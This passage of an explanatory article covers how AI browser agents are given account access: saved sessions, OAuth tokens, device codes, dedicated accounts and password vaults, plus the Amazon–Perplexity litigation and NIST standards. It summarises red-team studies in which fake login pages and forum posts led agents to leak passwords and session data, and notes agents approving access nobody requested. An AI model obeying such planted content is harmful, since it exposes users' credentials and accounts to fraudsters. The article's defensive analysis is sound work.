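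In a simulation with 508 attack cases and six models, the saved approvals raised the attacks' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. In live tests on OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent Goose, the average increase was 24.9 points over 55 cases. These figures don't apply directly to website logins, because logging in to a site is different from giving permission to run a command. But a saved login session creates a similar problem. The bookkeeper agreed to let the agent match invoices this afternoon, and the saved session lets it into the accounts for any later task.

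People may also rarely delete cookies by hand. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) cites a 2007 finding that 31% of US users deleted their cookies within a month. If people treated an agent's browser the same way, more than two-thirds of 30-day logins would last the full 30 days. This is only a rough guide, because the figure is almost 20 years old and describes people's own browsers. The share could be even smaller for a cloud browser, where clearing cookies requires a settings page that many users will never open. Products shouldn't depend on users remembering to clear cookies, and an option to sign out when the task ends would help.

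The bookkeeper has little reason to keep the session between monthly runs. A 30-day session will often have expired by the time next month's invoices are ready, so keeping it saves at most one login and leaves access to the firm's accounts open for a month. Someone who runs the task every morning has more reason to keep the session, and could still end it each Friday. For work that has to run overnight, when nobody is available to sign in, a dedicated account is better than a person's saved session.

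## Giving the agent its own limited access

An agent using a person's session can do nearly everything that person can do. Many sites can instead give the agent *delegated access*, a separate permission with its own limits and expiry. The bookkeeper's password and session then stay on the bookkeeper's own devices, and the firm can cancel the agent's access without signing anyone else out.

### How OAuth gives an agent part of an account

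OAuth is the usual standard for delegated access. People use it when they click "Connect" to let one service read their data from another. It normally gives access to a site's API, the interface through which programs request data directly, so the agent doesn't have to click through web pages. If the accounting site supports OAuth, the connection works like this:

1. On their own laptop, the bookkeeper chooses "Connect accounting site" in the agent's product. The product sends the laptop's browser to the accounting site, along with the app's name and the *scope*, which is the list of permissions it wants.
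2. The bookkeeper signs in there as usual. A passkey or security key works, because this browser is on the laptop and not in a data centre.
3. The site shows the app's name and the requested permissions, and the bookkeeper approves them.
4. The site sends the browser back to the agent's service with a single-use code that expires within minutes.
5. The agent's service exchanges the code for an *access token*. It must also present a random value that it generated at the start, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
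6. The service attaches the token to each request. The site checks the scope and the expiry time before it responds.

The site enforces these limits itself. If a fraudulent invoice persuades the model to request something outside the scope, the site refuses.

A one-hour access token ends the agent's access after an hour only if the site has not also issued a *refresh token*. Many sites do issue one, and the agent's service can exchange it for new access tokens for weeks or months.

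The bookkeeper should also give consent on their own laptop and never in a browser the agent controls. In Hossen's tests, agents in a signed-in session approved another company's access to the account without the user asking for it.

### The bookkeeper's one-hour token

Suppose the accounting site issues the agent a one-hour token that can only read invoices, with no refresh token. The agent can't read payments with it, so the bookkeeper exports the month's payments on the laptop and uploads the file. The agent reads the 120 invoices, compares them with the file and returns a list of proposed matches. The bookkeeper checks the list and enters the matches.

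| | Session after a handover | One-hour token for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Export the customer list | Yes | No |
| Record a match | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, if the bookkeeper can | No |
| Add a user or an API key | Yes, if the bookkeeper can | No |
| How long a stolen copy works | Up to 30 days | Up to one hour |
| Name in the site's log | The bookkeeper | Usually the connected app |

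Limited access helps most against the fraudster from the earlier example. The note about new bank details still reaches the model, and the model may still accept it, but the site rejects the agent's attempt to change the supplier's record. A thief who copies the token also has up to an hour to use it, compared with up to 30 days for a 30-day cookie.

An hour is still enough time to download every invoice the firm has. Invoices contain customers' names, prices and suppliers' bank details. Revoking the token doesn't bring back data that someone has already copied. If the agent has web access, it could also be tricked into sending the invoices to another website.

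The fraudster can still try to persuade the bookkeeper through the agent. The agent might report that a supplier has changed banks, and the bookkeeper might then update the record by hand. But with a read-only token, a person has to make that change, which gives the firm a chance to phone the supplier first.

The bookkeeper also loses some convenience, because the agent can no longer record a match or correct an obvious typing error. A scope that let the agent record matches but not edit suppliers would suit this task better, if the site offers one.

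### Approving a distant machine with a short code

Some agents run where there is no convenient browser, such as in a terminal on a remote server. The *device authorisation flow*, an OAuth extension that the IETF published as RFC 8628 in 2019, lets a person approve the agent's access from their own phone or laptop. It was designed for devices like televisions and printers.

1. The agent's machine contacts the accounting site and receives two codes. It keeps the long one and displays the short one, with a web address. The short code in the standard's example is WDJB-MJHT.
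2. The bookkeeper opens the address on a phone, signs in and enters the short code.
3. The site shows what the machine is requesting, and the bookkeeper approves it.
4. Meanwhile, the agent's machine asks the site every few seconds whether the approval has arrived. After the bookkeeper approves, the reply contains the token.

The bookkeeper can use a passkey here, because the sign-in happens on the phone. The password never reaches the agent's machine either.

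However, an attacker can start the same process on their own machine and send the bookkeeper the short code, with a message saying the agent needs it to continue. The bookkeeper opens the real accounting site, signs in with a passkey and approves the request, and the site gives the token to the attacker. Neither checking the address nor using a phishing-resistant factor helps, because the site is real. In February 2025, Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-2372 had used this trick for months, with fake meeting invitations.

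RFC 8628 recommends that sites tell people they are authorising a device and ask them to confirm that they have it with them. This works for a television, but a cloud agent's computer is never with the user, so people who use one regularly will learn to ignore the question.

Users are safer entering a code only if they started the connection themselves and the agent's product shows the same code. A narrow scope limits the damage if they enter a code they shouldn't.

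### An account of the agent's own

If the site has no suitable API, the firm can create a separate user account for the agent. The account's role might allow the agent to read invoices and record matches, but not to edit suppliers or add users. The agent works through the ordinary web pages. Signing in still creates a session cookie, but a thief who copies it can do only what the role allows. The site also logs the agent's actions under its own account name, and the firm can disable the account without locking the bookkeeper out.

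Because the account has so few permissions, its seed for generating sign-in codes can also be stored in a vault, so that the agent can sign in overnight without a person's help.

A dedicated account has drawbacks too. Many business sites charge for each user, and some offer only two roles, such as administrator and standard user. The firm also has to remember to delete the account when it stops using the agent. Consumers often don't have this option, because a shopping or streaming account usually has a single login.

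### Keeping tokens off the agent's machine

Cursor recommends running tool servers outside the agent's machine. The server can then hold the OAuth token, so malicious packages on the machine can't steal it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard way for AI models to find and use outside tools that relies on OAuth for permissions.

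The developer can also restrict the tool to less than its token allows. If the accounting site offers only a single scope that covers everything, the tool server can still provide just one function, which reads invoices. The limit then depends on the tool server's code rather than on the site. The server also holds a powerful token, perhaps one for each of many customers, so it is a more attractive target than one agent's machine.

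MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary of NIST's advice from August 2026, notes that MCP itself includes a warning against using elicitation to request sensitive information. False requests are as much a risk in elicitation as in a handover.

Agents that work on a company's own systems can use short-lived machine identities instead of stored secrets. SPIFFE is a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When the agent starts, SPIRE checks which program it is and where it is running, then issues an identity document that the agent presents to the company's database. The document often lasts an hour or less, so a copy found in a log the next day would no longer work.

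This document identifies the program but not the person who asked for the work, so the firm has to record the person separately. A commercial accounting site is also unlikely to accept it, so the bookkeeper would probably benefit from SPIFFE only if the firm ran its own accounting system.

### Filling a password without showing it to the model

Filling in the password from a vault such as 1Password doesn't limit the agent's access. The vault can keep the password from the model, but the site still signs the browser in as the bookkeeper and issues the same 30-day cookie as it would after a handover.

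Some company also has to store the password. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon said Meta's agent Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage and can't see them. Both could be true, because a company can store a password without giving its model access to it.

It also matters who chooses which password to fill. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested whether a team of agents protects logins better than a single agent. In the team, a dispatcher passed each task to one of five specialists, such as one for shopping or one for files. Only a separate credential manager could access saved passwords. The single agent had all the same tools as the team. The attacker controlled only web pages and messages.

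In the password attack, the user asked the agent to reply to an email and visit a product link in it. The link led to ebuy.shop, which showed a fake Amazon login page. The team's shopping specialist saw the word "Amazon" and asked the credential manager to sign in, which submitted the user's Amazon password to ebuy.shop. The attacker got the full login in 241 of 288 runs and part of it in two others.

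A second attack went after the session. The checkout page showed an error, and the user had told the agent to look online for fixes. A forum post advised saving the current session data to a file and uploading it to a "validation service", which belonged to the attacker. The table shows how often each attack fully succeeded, with 36 runs behind each figure:

| Model | Password, one agent | Password, team | Session, one agent | Session, team |
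|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Separating the passwords from the other agents did not protect the passwords. It made them much less safe with GPT-5.4, the only model that often resisted the password attack. Malla and Siby think that context is lost as agents pass a task along. The credential manager received a request from a trusted agent to sign in to Amazon, and the request included nothing about the strange email.

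The lower figure for GPT-5.2's team in the session attack is weak evidence that the team is safer. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams that Malla and Siby examined, an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked the tool it needed.

Stricter instructions reduced the session attack's success rate to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.4's team still gave away the password in 58% of runs. In five runs of the password attack, the agent reported that the page's name didn't match its address. In three of those runs it still leaked the password, because it found no saved login for ebuy.shop and tried the one for Amazon instead.

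A third attack, which worked only on teams of agents, led two agents to pass a task back and forth until the software crashed. It succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These models are now old, the websites were simulations, and the password task included an instruction to open the attacker's link. The credential manager could also read the passwords, which Claude can't do with 1Password. The results therefore don't show how often a commercial vault would fail, but they are good evidence against letting a model choose which password to use. An ordinary password manager, which matches passwords to website addresses, would not have offered one for ebuy.shop. Malla and Siby similarly recommend fixed controls that don't depend on a model's judgement.

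### Why people still sign in for agents

Many sites have no API that a customer can use, or have one that lacks the function a task needs. A small supplier's ordering page may never get an API. The main advantage of handover is that it works on almost any site with a login page.

Where OAuth is available, the scopes may be too broad. An accounting site might offer only "read" and "read and write". To record matches, the agent would need "read and write", which might also let it change suppliers' bank details. @IT reports that NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests for finer permissions. An app can use it to request permission for something as specific as one payment of a fixed amount to a named payee, but only if the site supports it.

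Setting up limited access also takes time. The agent's developer usually has to register with each site, and a dedicated account needs an administrator. If this takes the bookkeeper's firm an hour and a handover takes two minutes a month, the firm would need 30 months to recover the time, so the reason to set up limited access is security.

If the agent's product already has a connection to the accounting site with suitably limited access, the bookkeeper should use it. For regular work without such a connection, a dedicated account is worth the hour it takes to set up. Handover makes most sense for a single task on a site that offers neither option, especially if the account can't move money.

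### When the site hasn't agreed

The bookkeeper can allow an agent to use the account, but the company that runs the accounting site may still forbid it. With OAuth, the company has usually accepted the app in advance, because the developer had to register it. After a handover, the company may not know that an agent is involved.

Amazon began blocking Muse from its store on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports that customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon blocked Muse even though these customers had given it permission.

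Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a label called a user-agent string, but any program can send any label. A signed request is harder to fake:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a known web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it for long or on another site.
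3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The site looks up the operator on its *allowlist*, the list of agents it accepts, and decides what this one may do.

An IETF working group has been developing Web Bot Auth, a standard for signing the requests that agents send to websites. OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent signed its requests in a similar way. A website can use the signature to identify the agent's operator, but not to tell whether the account holder agreed to the task or whether the model is following a fraudster's instructions.

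Agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block, which may discourage developers from having their agents do so. Allowlists could also favour large companies, since site owners are more likely to approve OpenAI's agent than one from a developer they don't know.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would identify the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main US law against hacking, and under a similar California law.

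In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. It found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An earlier case also suggests that a user's permission isn't always enough. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop.

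The Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Comet runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. On these facts, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

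Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity. But the ruling is narrow. It leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and it doesn't settle cases where a company has more control over its agent.

Unlike Comet, the bookkeeper's cloud browser runs in a data centre, and the company that runs the machine contacts the accounting site directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry greater legal risk. The ruling may therefore offer little protection to the companies behind cloud browsers.

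Amazon has kept the case going:

- In August it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.
- On 10 September the court refused and left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.
- On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.
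- On 20 November the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*.
- By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports.

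No court has yet made a final ruling on whether a site can keep out an agent its customer has invited. The bookkeeper's more immediate risk is that the accounting site blocks the agent or suspends the account for breaking its terms. Losing access to the books at the end of the month would cost the firm far more than the agent saves, so the terms are worth reading before the first handover.

### Which standards for agents are in use

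NIST proposed a project on agent identity in February 2026. Booth and colleagues planned to begin with agents inside companies and asked for comments. NIST received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and decided to cover consumer products as well. Most respondents wanted to extend existing standards rather than replace them.

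Fisher (2026) warned in *Back to the Future*, an August post on NIST's blog, about several habits that security specialists have spent decades trying to end. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the list: sharing credentials, relying on static tokens, giving overly broad access and asking people for too many approvals. Handover still gives the agent broad access under someone else's name.

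NIST described work on reducing the number of approvals with a "flight plan", which a person approves before the task starts. The bookkeeper might approve reading 120 invoices and recording matches, and the software would stop the agent if it tried anything else.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. Under these, each agent has its own identity, which the firm can trace to whoever started the agent (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent can't alter the record of its actions. The one-hour token comes much closer to meeting these principles than the bookkeeper's 30-day session, which meets almost none of them.

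| Work | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and the OpenID Foundation's OpenID Connect | Limited permissions, and sign-in across services | In wide use |
| MCP | Connecting models to tools | In use, with permissions based on a draft of OAuth 2.1 |
| SPIFFE | Identities for programs | In use for company software, and under consideration at NIST for agents |
| The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN | Asking a separate policy service whether to allow an action | A general specification that NIST considers relevant to agents |
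| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens | Preventing theft and misuse of tokens | Final since 15 September |
| NIST's ten principles | Design goals for agent identity | Published, but current technology doesn't fully meet them all |
| NIST's practice guide | Worked examples for companies | Still to come |
| FIDO Alliance discussions about agents | How authentication should treat people and agents | At an early stage in August, according to NIST |

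The guidelines NIST (2026) finalised in September cover tokens in general, so companies can apply them to agents now. DPoP, one method of protecting tokens, ties a token to a private key, much as a device-bound session does with a cookie.

Better identity standards won't show whether the agent is doing what the person wanted. At the FIDO Alliance's 2026 conference, the technology chief of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised the case of an agent acting under a valid passkey sign-in when nobody has verified its specific task. NIST's practice guide may eventually help. For now, the bookkeeper's firm can use only what its accounting site supports, which will often be an OAuth connection or a separate user account with a limited role.
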